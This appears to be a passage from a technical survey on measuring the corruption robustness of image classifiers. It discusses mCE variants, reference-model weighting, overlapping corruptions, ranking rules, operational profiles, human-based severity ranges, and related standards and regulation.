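*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) contains an example of the problem with measuring only the decline in accuracy. Two sizes of the network ConvNeXt have the same average accuracy on ImageNet-C, 63.17%. The larger one has a worse relative mCE (69.6 against 67.5) only because it is more accurate on ordinary images (86.29% against 85.52%).

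The survey also shows that the old finding of little progress no longer holds. BEiTv2-L, a large vision transformer, has an mCE of 28.6 and a relative mCE of 29.7, and it loses 9.6 points of accuracy under corruption, compared with AlexNet's 35.4. It is well ahead of AlexNet on every measure in the table except corrupted error divided by clean error, where both score about 1.8.

### Does the choice of reference model matter?

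Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do" in place of AlexNet, even one that misclassifies every image, which would make mCE the plain mean error. But the choice of baseline can change which of two models has the lower mCE. Suppose model U misclassifies 20% of blurred images and 60% of occluded ones, and model V misclassifies 40% of each.

| Summary | U | V | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
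| Plain mean error | 40% | 40% | Tie |
| Mean normalised error, reference errs on 40% of blurred and 80% of occluded images | 0.625 | 0.75 | U |
| Mean normalised error, reference errs on 80% of blurred and 40% of occluded images | 0.875 | 0.75 | V |
| Geometric mean of the errors | 34.6% | 40% | U |
| Error on the worst nuisance | 60% | 40% | V |

Dividing by a reference is a way of assigning weights. If $\bar E_c$ is a model's error under corruption $c$ averaged over severities, then

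$$\mathrm{mCE}=\sum_{c} w_c\,\bar E_c,\qquad w_c=\frac{1}{15\,\bar E^{\text{ref}}_c}.$$

A nuisance gets more weight when the reference model handles it well. With the first reference in the table, each point of error on blurred images counts twice as much as a point on occluded ones, and with the second it counts half as much. Neither set of weights depends on how often a user will encounter blur or occlusion.

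On ImageNet-C the effect is modest. AlexNet's average error ranges from 56.5% under brightness changes to 92.3% under impulse noise (similar to salt-and-pepper specks), so no corruption counts more than about 1.6 times as much as another. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, plain mean accuracy and mCE rank models in nearly the same order. The order differs mostly for models with close scores, such as the smaller ConvNeXt and a transformer called VOLO-D3. ConvNeXt's mean accuracy is 0.5 points higher, but VOLO-D3's mCE is better by 0.2.

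The weights are much less even in relative mCE, because the denominator is AlexNet's increase in error. That increase is 13.0 points for brightness and 48.8 for impulse noise, so an extra mistake under brightness counts almost four times as much. A single corruption can therefore affect the overall score noticeably. AlexNet's error rises by only 17.2 points under JPEG compression, where SqueezeNet, a small network, has a relative corruption error of 229. That result alone raises SqueezeNet's relative mCE from 110 to 118.

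Changing the reference and dataset can also change the conclusion about a real training method. In *DFM-X*, Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AugMix, then added their own method, which filters some training images to keep only the spatial frequencies important for recognising another class. The version in the table filtered 30% of the training images. The reference was an ordinary ResNet-18, and the test covered 19 corruptions.

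| Training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Mean accuracy, corrupted images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 93.39% | 83.47% | 76.4 | 72.7 |
| AugMix and DFM-X | 91.44% | 83.65% | 80.7 | 58.2 |

Adding the method leaves mean accuracy almost unchanged, but makes mCE clearly worse and relative mCE much better. The mild corruptions probably explain the rise in mCE. The reference network gets only 7.85% of ordinary images wrong and makes few errors under a very mild corruption, so each error by the tested network counts heavily. If a corruption adds no errors, the loss of two points in ordinary accuracy raises the corruption error from 84 to 109. Relative mCE improves because the network with the method starts from a lower accuracy and so falls less.

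### The geometric mean

The geometric mean of $k$ numbers is the $k$-th root of their product. If the tester divides each error by a reference error and takes the geometric mean, the result is

$$\Big(\prod_{c=1}^{k}\frac{\bar E^f_c}{\bar E^{\text{ref}}_c}\Big)^{1/k}=\frac{\big(\prod_c \bar E^f_c\big)^{1/k}}{\big(\prod_c \bar E^{\text{ref}}_c\big)^{1/k}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every model, so changing the reference rescales all the scores but never changes their order.

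With two nuisances, this is the only way to get an order that doesn't depend on the reference, provided that the rule treats the nuisances alike and ranks lower errors as better. For example, a model W that errs on 30% of blurred and 40% of occluded images has the same product of errors as U. If the reference errs on 50% of blurred and 100% of occluded images, U's normalised errors are 0.4 and 0.6, and W's are 0.6 and 0.4, so a rule that treats the nuisances alike must rank the two models equally. The same argument applies to any two models with equal products, so a model with a smaller product must rank higher.

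The geometric mean is independent of the reference, but it gives great weight to errors close to zero. A model that misclassifies 0.1% of blurred images and 90% of occluded ones has a geometric mean error of 3%. This is lower than the 4% for a model that misclassifies 4% of each, even though the second model is far better for most purposes.

The order depends on whether the tester uses errors or accuracies, as it previously depended on the choice of reference model. U's accuracies of 80% and 40% have a geometric mean of 56.6%, compared with 60% for V, so V now wins.

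Plain mean error has neither problem. It ranks models in the same order as mean accuracy, and it assumes that mistakes are equally bad under every nuisance. Averaging differences or retentions also weights the nuisances equally, because the amount subtracted or the divisor is the same for every nuisance, so only the comparison between models changes.

### Near-duplicates count as several votes

Even a plain mean depends on how the benchmark's designers divided nuisances into kinds. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no occluding objects, so a network that handles noise badly has three low scores averaged into its result.

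Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how far two corruptions test the same weakness. They train one network on ordinary images, a second that also sees corruption $c_1$ and a third that also sees $c_2$. If training on either corruption helps with the other, the two overlap. Writing $R$ for retention, with the corruption tested below and the network above, the overlapping score is

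$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}.$$

Suppose the ordinary network retains 50% of its accuracy under each of two corruptions, and training on either one raises retention to 90% under that corruption and 80% under the other. The gains are 40 and 30 percentage points, so each fraction is $30/40$ and the score is 0.75, compared with 1 for identical corruptions.

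In ImageNet-C, the three types of noise overlapped strongly, and so did many corruptions that damage texture, including blurs, pixelation and compression. The pattern was very similar for two architectures. Producing the scores took thirty trained networks and two weeks on one GPU, using a tenth of ImageNet's classes.

Laugros and colleagues then split the benchmark into the eight corruptions that overlapped most (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four trained using methods intended to make them more robust. SIN+IN training adds pictures redrawn in artistic styles, and ANT adds noise chosen to be difficult. They also tested the models on images partly covered by a plain square, a corruption that overlapped with nothing in ImageNet-C. The first three columns show the models' corruption errors, and the other two are calculated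 from these.

| Training | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Covering square | Mean over ImageNet-C's 15 | Mean of the first three columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 63 | 77.3 | 72.3 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 69 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 63 | 65.5 | 64.7 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 71 | 63.7 | 66.3 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 72 | 60.9 | 64.7 |

All four methods improve on ordinary training by the standard score, mCE, but three of them do worse than ordinary training when a square covers part of the object. DeepAugment has the best mCE and the worst result under occlusion. AugMix catches up with DeepAugment if occlusion counts as one of three equal groups, but DeepAugment keeps a lead of almost four points if occlusion is only added as a sixteenth corruption. A benchmark can therefore include occlusion but give it too little weight to affect the result.

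Laugros and colleagues attribute the larger gains on the eight overlapping corruptions to the benchmark's imbalance, since the inventors of several of these methods evaluated them on ImageNet-C. That is plausible, but noise and blur may also be easier to fix. The results under the covering square are stronger evidence, because they show that a good mCE doesn't imply robustness to occlusion.

They suggest adding a corruption only if it overlaps with none of those already included. This would stop overlapping corruptions from getting extra weight by accident, but it would give a nuisance that users meet daily the same weight as one they never meet. For an existing benchmark, it is simpler to average within each family and then across families. The tester still has to choose the families, but anyone can see the choice.

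There is some evidence that selecting corruptions more carefully gives a more useful score. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) describes benchmarks built from selected corruptions. On average, their scores correlated with robustness on three collections of unaltered images (difficult photographs, sketches and artistic renditions) much more closely than ImageNet-C's scores did. The paper recommends the benchmark whose corruptions overlap least.

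The choice of corruptions can also decide which of two strong models looks better. The survey by Wang and colleagues includes a second set of corruptions, which its designers chose to look as different as possible from ImageNet-C's. The transformer VOLO-D4 has a slightly better mCE than MaxViT-L, another transformer, on ImageNet-C (44.8 against 46.0), but MaxViT-L is ahead by ten points on the second set (36.7 against 46.9).

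### Combining rankings instead of scores

A tester could avoid the question of scale by ranking the models under each nuisance and averaging the ranks. The size of an error and the choice of reference model would then no longer matter, but the order of two models could depend on which other models are in the table.

Adding models to a comparison can reverse the order of two models' average ranks, even when their own results stay the same. Suppose model J beats model K under noise and fog, and K beats J under occlusion. If only these two are compared, J has an average rank of 1.33 and K has 1.67. If two more models finish behind both under noise and fog but between K and J under occlusion, J's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2. K's ranks stay at 2, 2 and 1, so K moves into first place.

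Comparing each pair of models by majority vote across nuisances avoids this but can produce a cycle. If the models rank, from best to worst, J, K, L under noise, K, L, J under fog, and L, J, K under occlusion, then J beats K, K beats L and L beats J, each by two nuisances to one.

Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, shows that these faults are unavoidable for any rule that uses only the models' rankings under each nuisance. With three or more models, no such rule can always meet all four conditions: the combined ranking is consistent, a model that does better than another under every nuisance ranks above it, the order of two models doesn't depend on the others, and no single nuisance determines the whole ranking.

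The theorem does not apply to a mean of error rates, because the mean uses the sizes of the errors. But taking the mean assumes that a percentage point of error under fog is comparable with one under noise. The tester has to accept either that assumption or one of the faults of rankings.

When models rank in the same order under every nuisance, any reasonable rule for combining the results gives that order. The more the rankings differ between nuisances, the more the choice of rule matters. If designers follow the advice to drop overlapping corruptions, their benchmark's overall ranking will therefore tend to depend more on how they combine the results.

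### Different scores with the same name

Researchers also use the name mCE for different formulas. AlexNet scores 100 on ImageNet-C under the original definition, and the table shows what it would score under two others.

| Source | Formula for mCE | AlexNet's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | Errors summed over severities, divided by AlexNet's, then averaged over corruptions | 100 |
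| Guo and colleagues | Plain mean error, with no reference model | 78.9 |
| Drenkow and colleagues | Sum of 75 ratios, one for each corruption and severity | 75 |

Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) say in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* that they depart from the original formula. Their relative mCE is likewise a plain difference between two error rates. Their formula gives ResNet-50 a score of 61.0. A reader who compared this with original scores would think ResNet-50 about as good as ResNeXt-101, a much larger network with an original mCE of 62.2.

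The formula in Drenkow and colleagues' paper may be a slip, since the scores they quote from other papers are on the original scale. Using it can change the ranking of models as well as their scores, because taking a ratio at each severity gives more weight to mild corruption. Suppose the reference model errs on 20% of mildly blurred images and 80% of severely blurred ones, and another model errs on 30% and 60%. Dividing the second model's total by the reference's gives $90/100=0.9$, which is better than the reference's score of 1. Averaging the ratios for the two severities, 1.5 and 0.75, gives 1.125, which is worse.

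Scores also differ in the reference they are measured against. The *DFM-X* scores use a ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues trained themselves. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) report scores of 52.0 and 61.2 for two networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, relative to a baseline from an earlier paper. Those scores can't be compared with the 76.4 for AugMix in *DFM-X*, although all three have the same name. For ImageNet-C, Fischer and Alemi note that research groups prepare the images in slightly different ways. They took both the images and AlexNet's errors from the same earlier paper, and they report the plain mean error alongside mCE.

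Few papers do that. The survey by Wang and colleagues collects published ImageNet-C results for 25 methods, only three of which have both a mean error and an mCE. Those three can be roughly checked, because dividing the mean error by AlexNet's 78.9% should give approximately the mCE. This gives 57.0 for PRIME, against a reported 57.5, and 65.0 for AdaBN, against 64.9. For AFA it gives 58.6, but the reported mCE is 68, so the two AFA figures probably come from different networks or different formulas.

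The same formula can give different scores for networks with the same name. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 in the original paper and 68.0 in the survey. The survey's version is also four points more accurate on ordinary images, so it evidently has different trained weights.

Most papers avoid these problems by reporting accuracy. Of the 38 image classification studies that Drenkow and colleagues reviewed in 2021, 28 used accuracy and seven used mCE.

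Recent benchmarks use different rules. LIBERO-MOR (2026) averages robot success rates with no reference policy, and BRUCE (2026) averages several measures of degradation into an index. SwordBench (2026), which tests methods for steering a model's internal representations of images, uses only Gaussian noise and shot noise from ImageNet-C, at severity 4, because no other corruption lowered accuracy consistently across networks. It omits severity 5, where the corruption often hides the object. This selection makes the results easy to interpret, but the two noises overlap so strongly that they test little more than one weakness.

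### Reporting the worst entry beside the mean

Every rule for combining nuisances involves arbitrary choices, so it is safest to publish the robustness profile and treat any mean as a summary of it. Readers can then apply different weights or spot a model that does best in every row. The comparison of AlexNet and ResNet-50 on five scales was possible only because Hendrycks and Dietterich published AlexNet's error rates and a score for each corruption, rather than just the mCE of 76.7.

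Most readers will still look at one number first, and a mean can hide a nearly total failure, such as π0.5's under strong motion blur. Printing the worst entry and its name next to the mean adds only one number. U and V both have a mean error of 40%, but U's worst entry is 60% (occlusion), while V's is 40%. A buyer whose objects are often half hidden can see from this that V is the better choice.

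The worst result, like the mean, depends on whether errors are raw or relative to a reference model. ResNet-50's highest average error is 76.6%, under impulse noise, which is also AlexNet's hardest corruption. Relative to AlexNet, ResNet-50 does worst under glass blur, where its corruption error is 89. An engineer can use the relative result to see where ResNet-50 improved least on AlexNet, but it changes with the reference model. The raw error is therefore better to report, and a buyer can use it to see where the network will fail most often.

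If a profile lists severities separately, its worst entry will nearly always come from the strongest setting of some corruption, so two models' worst entries are comparable only if both models were evaluated on the same test.

Chance also makes the worst of many entries look worse than it is. LIBERO-MOR has 66 combinations of perturbation and strength, with 200 attempts at each. A policy with a true success rate of 50% on all of them would have a standard error of 3.5 points per entry, and its lowest measured entry would typically be about 42%. The effect is negligible on ImageNet-C, which has 50,000 images per entry. On a small benchmark, the tester can rerun the worst setting with fresh trials and report the second result.

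## Which nuisances should be tested, and how strongly?

A tester who publishes a full profile still has to decide what to include in it. Suppose two new models, A and B, are tested under occlusion. A correctly labels 95% of mildly occluded objects and 40% of severely occluded ones, while B correctly labels 88% and 60%.

| Weight on mild and severe occlusion | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 67.5% | 74.0% | B |
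| 90% and 10% | 89.5% | 85.2% | A |
| 100% and 0% | 95.0% | 88.0% | A |

The last row is the result if the tester never tries severe occlusion. Leaving out a whole nuisance has the same effect, because it gives that nuisance a weight of zero. Every summary therefore depends on a list of nuisances, a range of severities and a set of weights, even if nobody chose them deliberately.

A buyer can choose between A and B without exact weights, knowing only whether more or less than about 26% of occluded objects are severely occluded. A leads by 7 points under mild occlusion and B leads by 20 under severe occlusion. If a share $w$ of the occluded objects is severely occluded, the two models tie when $7(1-w)=20w$, which gives $w=7/27$, or about 26%.

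### Weights from the intended use

Software engineers use the term operational profile for how often each kind of input will occur when people use a program. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the idea to classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the classifier's failure rate $\lambda_i$ in each cell, and weight it by the probability $\mathrm{Op}_i$ that the next input falls there:

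$$\lambda=\sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i .$$

The result $\lambda$ is the chance that the classifier gets the next input wrong. For models A and B, the cells are "mild" and "severe".

In one experiment, the inputs were points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. Weighting the cells equally gave a failure rate of 0.30%, while weighting them by the estimated operational profile gave 0.49%. In this case, equal weights made the classifier look safer than it was.

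Both figures may be too low, because the classifier's ordinary test error was 1.8%. Dong and colleagues assume that their dataset follows the operational profile, so test error should estimate the same failure rate. One possible reason for the gap is that, in cells without data, they take the classifier's own most common answer as the correct label, so a classifier that is wrong throughout such a cell appears to be always right.

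Images have too many possible pixel values for a grid of this kind, so the team estimates the profile from a compressed description of each image. A tester interested in only one nuisance has an easier job. Suppose a warehouse manager looks at 400 randomly chosen camera images of occluded objects and finds severe occlusion in 40. The estimated share is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 13%. That is well below 26%, so the manager should choose A. If the shelves are much fuller in December and the share rises to 30%, B is better for that month.

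Some mistakes also matter more than others. Dong and colleagues give the example of a traffic-light classifier, in which mistaking a red light for green is dangerous while the reverse mostly hurts performance. With the 90/10 weights, for every hundred occluded objects, choosing A over B avoids 6.3 mistakes under mild occlusion and adds 2 under severe occlusion. B is therefore better if a mistake under severe occlusion is more than about 3.2 times as bad as one under mild occlusion.

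In automated driving, the operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work, such as daylight, dry roads and low speed. The domain determines which nuisances and severities to test, and the operational profile gives their weights. For conditions outside the domain, it is more useful to test whether the system detects them and stops than whether it still identifies objects correctly.

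An operational profile can also direct the search for failures. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that methods that ignore the profile are likely to waste effort on failures that are unrealistic or that users almost never meet. They propose looking for failures that are relatively likely to occur in use. This is a good way to reduce the total number of mistakes, but a rare failure can still deserve attention if it could kill someone.

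### Ranges from human recognition

Many developers don't know where people will use their model, so they can't estimate a profile. They can still limit testing to severities that people cope with. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a change which doesn't lower people's accuracy shouldn't lower a model's accuracy either.

This requires a severity scale based on what people see, because the same setting can have opposite effects on two images. Brightening a dark photograph makes the object easier to recognise, while brightening a pale one makes it harder. Hu and colleagues use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives in the altered image. The visual change is

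$$\Delta=\max\big(0,\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}\big),$$

which runs from 0 for no loss of quality to 1 when all the visual information is gone.

About 2,000 people judged whether images showed a car after seeing each one for a fifth of a second. The tolerated range ends where their accuracy drops significantly. On ImageNet photographs, it ended at a visual change of 0.84 for frost and 0.94 for JPEG compression, but on the tiny images of CIFAR-10 it ended at 0.61 and 0.60. A range measured on one set of images therefore may not suit another. The range also depends on the task, since people can probably spot a car in an image too degraded to name its model. More viewing time would probably widen the range, as it did for objects in unusual poses.

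Changing the range of strengths tested can change which model looks best. On CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, the network RLAT was the best of seven at recognising cars under JPEG compression, with 99.1% accuracy. But CIFAR-10-C leaves out some of the stronger compression that people tolerate. Over the full range that people tolerate, RLAT was joint fifth with 94.4% accuracy, and the best network reached 97.0%.

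None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met their requirement with 95% confidence. This is less damning than it sounds, because the rule demands statistical proof that accuracy hasn't fallen at all. A model passes only if

$$\hat m_0-\hat m_t+1.645\,\hat\sigma\le 0,$$

where $\hat m_0$ and $\hat m_t$ are its estimated accuracies on original and altered images, and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard error of the difference. A model with exactly equal accuracy on both would pass only about one time in twenty. ResNet-50 lost 0.45 points under Gaussian noise, with a standard error of 0.61, so the left-hand side is about 1.5 points. It would have passed a rule that allowed a loss of two points, and a small stated allowance of this kind would make the requirement more useful.

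*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to the full range of visual change, with 14 corruptions and 7,718 participants. Like Gijzen and colleagues, Shen, Hu and colleagues score a model by the area under its accuracy curve, but they measure severity by visual change.

They found that ImageNet-C covers only part of this scale. Its images span 59% of the range for brightness but only 33% for motion blur and glass blur. For Gaussian noise, it has almost no images with a visual change below 0.5. When the test covers the full range of this noise, the ranking of two ResNet-50 versions trained on stylised pictures reverses.

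Even with full coverage, the score depends on the severity scale, because weights that are equal on one scale would be unequal on another. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a different distribution may suit a particular use better, such as one with more heavy snow for a system in the Arctic.

They also compare each network with people using two ratios. The first is one minus the average amount by which people lead the network, divided by people's average accuracy. The second is the average amount by which the network leads people, divided by the network's average accuracy. Suppose people score 90% over the milder half of the scale and 50% over the stronger half, while a network scores 80% and 60%. Both average 70%, so their averages don't show any difference. Each leads by 10 points over half the scale, which is 5 points averaged over the whole scale, so the ratios are 0.93 and 0.07. These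 ratios show that the network is less accurate than people in one part of the range and more accurate in another.

No network in the study matched people's accuracy over the full range of visual change, and the gap was largest for blur. But under Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85. An image can therefore contain enough information to identify an object even when people can't recognise it at a glance. The human limit is a reasonable minimum for the range of a test, but the test has to go further to show how a model behaves on images people can't recognise.

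Visual information fidelity (VIF) works only for changes to the pixels, such as noise, blur and altered colours. It can't measure the severity of a rotation or a new viewpoint. For a tilted mug, the tester has to measure the tilt in degrees and ask people directly at which angles they can still recognise it.

### Do artificial nuisances predict natural ones?

Most of these tests use artificial corruptions, which are easy to produce and control. Their results are useful to a buyer only if a model that withstands simulated blur also withstands blur from a real camera.

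Taori and colleagues concluded from their large collection of ImageNet models that robustness to synthetic changes was "at most weakly predictive" of robustness to natural ones. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variance. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

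These figures concern robustness averaged over many corruptions. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, was more closely related to robustness on newly collected photographs. But models trained on brightened or blurred images didn't gain much effective robustness on those photographs, so the relationship is probably not causal.

ImageNetV2 is also unlikely to show the benefits of resisting fog or noise, because it consists of ordinary photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet's. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) tested natural shifts that resemble particular corruptions more closely. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these, which is good evidence that simulated blur can stand in for real blur.

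They also tested networks on artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and on photographs of shop fronts and of clothing. The shop-front networks were trained on images from North America and tested on images from France. The table shows scores on ordinary images and then on shifted ones, for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training and with two methods that greatly improve its mCE. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for clothing, where each photograph can have several labels and the score is mean average precision.

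| Shift | Ordinary training | AugMix | DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic renditions | 92.1 → 36.1 | 92.9 → 41.1 | 92.5 → 42.2 |
| Shop fronts in France | 72.8 → 43.3 | 73.4 → 44.6 | 69.5 → 40.9 |
| Heavily occluded clothing | 77.6 → 41.2 | 80.4 → 42.8 | 79.7 → 42.8 |

On renditions, AugMix and DeepAugment each add 5 to 6 points of accuracy while barely changing accuracy on ordinary images. This contradicts the idea that training on artificial changes can't help with natural ones. On French shop fronts, AugMix gains about a point and DeepAugment loses more than two. On occluded clothing, both gain 1.6 points, but they gain at least as much on ordinary clothing, so the improvement isn't specific to occlusion.

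The occlusion result needs some caution. The networks learned from clothing with medium occlusion, and the ordinary network's score also fell, to 51.5, on clothing with little or no occlusion. Hidden fabric can't explain that drop, so the sets of photographs probably differ in other ways.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Corruption tests seem to predict performance under natural changes that affect texture and fine detail in a similar way, such as blur and, to some extent, artistic style. They are little help in predicting performance on foreign architecture or objects partly hidden behind others. Hendrycks and colleagues found no method that helped with every shift, and they recommend testing on several. Testers can check a simulated nuisance by photographing a few hundred objects under the real one and seeing whether the models rank in the same order.

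### Familiar corruptions and unforeseen ones

Training on a nuisance usually raises the score on that nuisance, sometimes by a lot. When Shen and colleagues briefly retrained a ResNet-50 on images with their corruptions, its accuracy over the full range of glass blur rose from 46.8% to 64.7%. This gain is useful to anyone whose camera produces similar blur, but the score is misleading if a buyer takes it as evidence of how the model will handle nuisances that nobody thought to include.

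The same problem arises when the training images are similar to the test images but not the same. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Mintun and colleagues that some training methods did well on ImageNet-C because their distortions were similar to its corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AugMix and DeepAugment use none of ImageNet-C's corruptions. But different operations can damage the same details, as noise, blur and pixelation do, so leaving the exact corruptions out of training doesn't guarantee that the test is new to the model.

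When models are trained on images from the web, nobody controls whether the training set includes the corruptions used to test them. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a large collection of web images, and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed images like those in ImageNet-C. They also used the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ, to compare benchmarks with LAION. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own benchmark, LAION-C. They conclude that most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer new to models trained on web images.

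LAION-C uses six distortions that are unlikely to occur even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another redraws it with bent vertical lines. The others shift strips of the image sideways, cover it with geometric shapes, paste on patches of other images, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Each has five strengths, which Li and colleagues adjusted so that accuracy falls from nearly perfect to chance for either people or one vision transformer.

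To check that the distorted images still contain enough information, they fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

| Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Shifted strips | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
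| Pasted patches | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Undistorted | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Average accuracy over the six distortions rose from 57.2% to 87.7%, while accuracy on undistorted images fell slightly. A buyer who saw only the 87.7% might think this model was far better at handling unfamiliar distortions, when it had been trained on the kinds used in the test.

The results also weaken one argument for LAION-C's novelty. Li and colleagues reason that if the same models do much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, LAION-C is probably less like the models' training data. But the fine-tuned model still misclassified about a third of the images with pasted patches after training on that distortion. An image can be hard to classify because little of the object is visible, even if the distortion is familiar. The search through LAION and the distance between collections are better evidence because neither depends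 on difficulty.

The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people on LAION-C, which seems to conflict with the result of Shen and colleagues. But the two studies used different distortions and models, and Li's participants had 2.5 seconds to view each image instead of a fifth of a second. Li and colleagues also compared the best person with the best model under each distortion, whereas Shen's team compared each network with average human performance.

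An artificial benchmark like this is most useful to a developer who wants some evidence of how a model will perform in unforeseen conditions. It is a poor guide for the warehouse manager, who will never see a mug drawn in vertical lines. It also loses its value once developers train on it, so Li and colleagues ask them not to.

Choosing test images because one model fails on them has a similar weakness. Taori and colleagues describe ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, but among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Much of the initial difficulty was specific to models like the ResNet-50 used to select the images.

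### Finding the cause of a failure

Once a test shows that a model does badly, an engineer needs to know which property of the images is responsible. The factor labels in ImageNet-X help because they apply to real photographs. If a model gets 15% of all images wrong but 30% of those labelled as partly blocked, occlusion is a likely cause. The difference doesn't prove it, because blocked objects may also be smaller or stand in more cluttered rooms.

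With 3DB, the engineer can test whether a box in front of the mug causes errors by itself or only when the mug also looks small. The engineer renders the same mug in the same room with and without the box, then moves the camera back and repeats the comparison. If the box alone causes the errors, training on more occluded objects is a sensible remedy. If the errors appear only when the mug is also small, a higher-resolution camera may help more. The engineer should then recreate a few failures with real objects, since results on 3DB's rendered scenes don't always carry over to photographs.

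Neither ImageNet-X nor 3DB provides weights for nuisances in another setting. ImageNet-X shows how rarely blocked objects occur in ImageNet, but not how often they occur in a crowded warehouse. 3DB renders whatever mixture of scenes its user requests, so the user has to choose the weights.

### Laws and technical standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but it leaves the choice of nuisances open. It specifies no robustness measure, severity range or passing score, and instead requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

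Article 13 is more specific about disclosure. The instructions for a high-risk system must state the level of robustness for which the provider tested it and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. An mCE alone would poorly meet this requirement, because it doesn't show which conditions reduce accuracy. Accuracy by nuisance and severity, with a description of the intended conditions, would meet it much better.

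The international standards on neural-network robustness also leave the choice open. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a 2021 technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessing robustness. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods such as verification. Neither prescribes one robustness score for every system. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards to support the Act, including specifications for robustness.

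Older safety rules can help set the passing score, though not choose the measure. Dong and colleagues describe the French railway principle that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and suggest average human performance as a similar target for many learning systems. For the warehouse, that would mean comparing the classifier with the people who sort the goods now, on the same shelves and with the same amount of occlusion.
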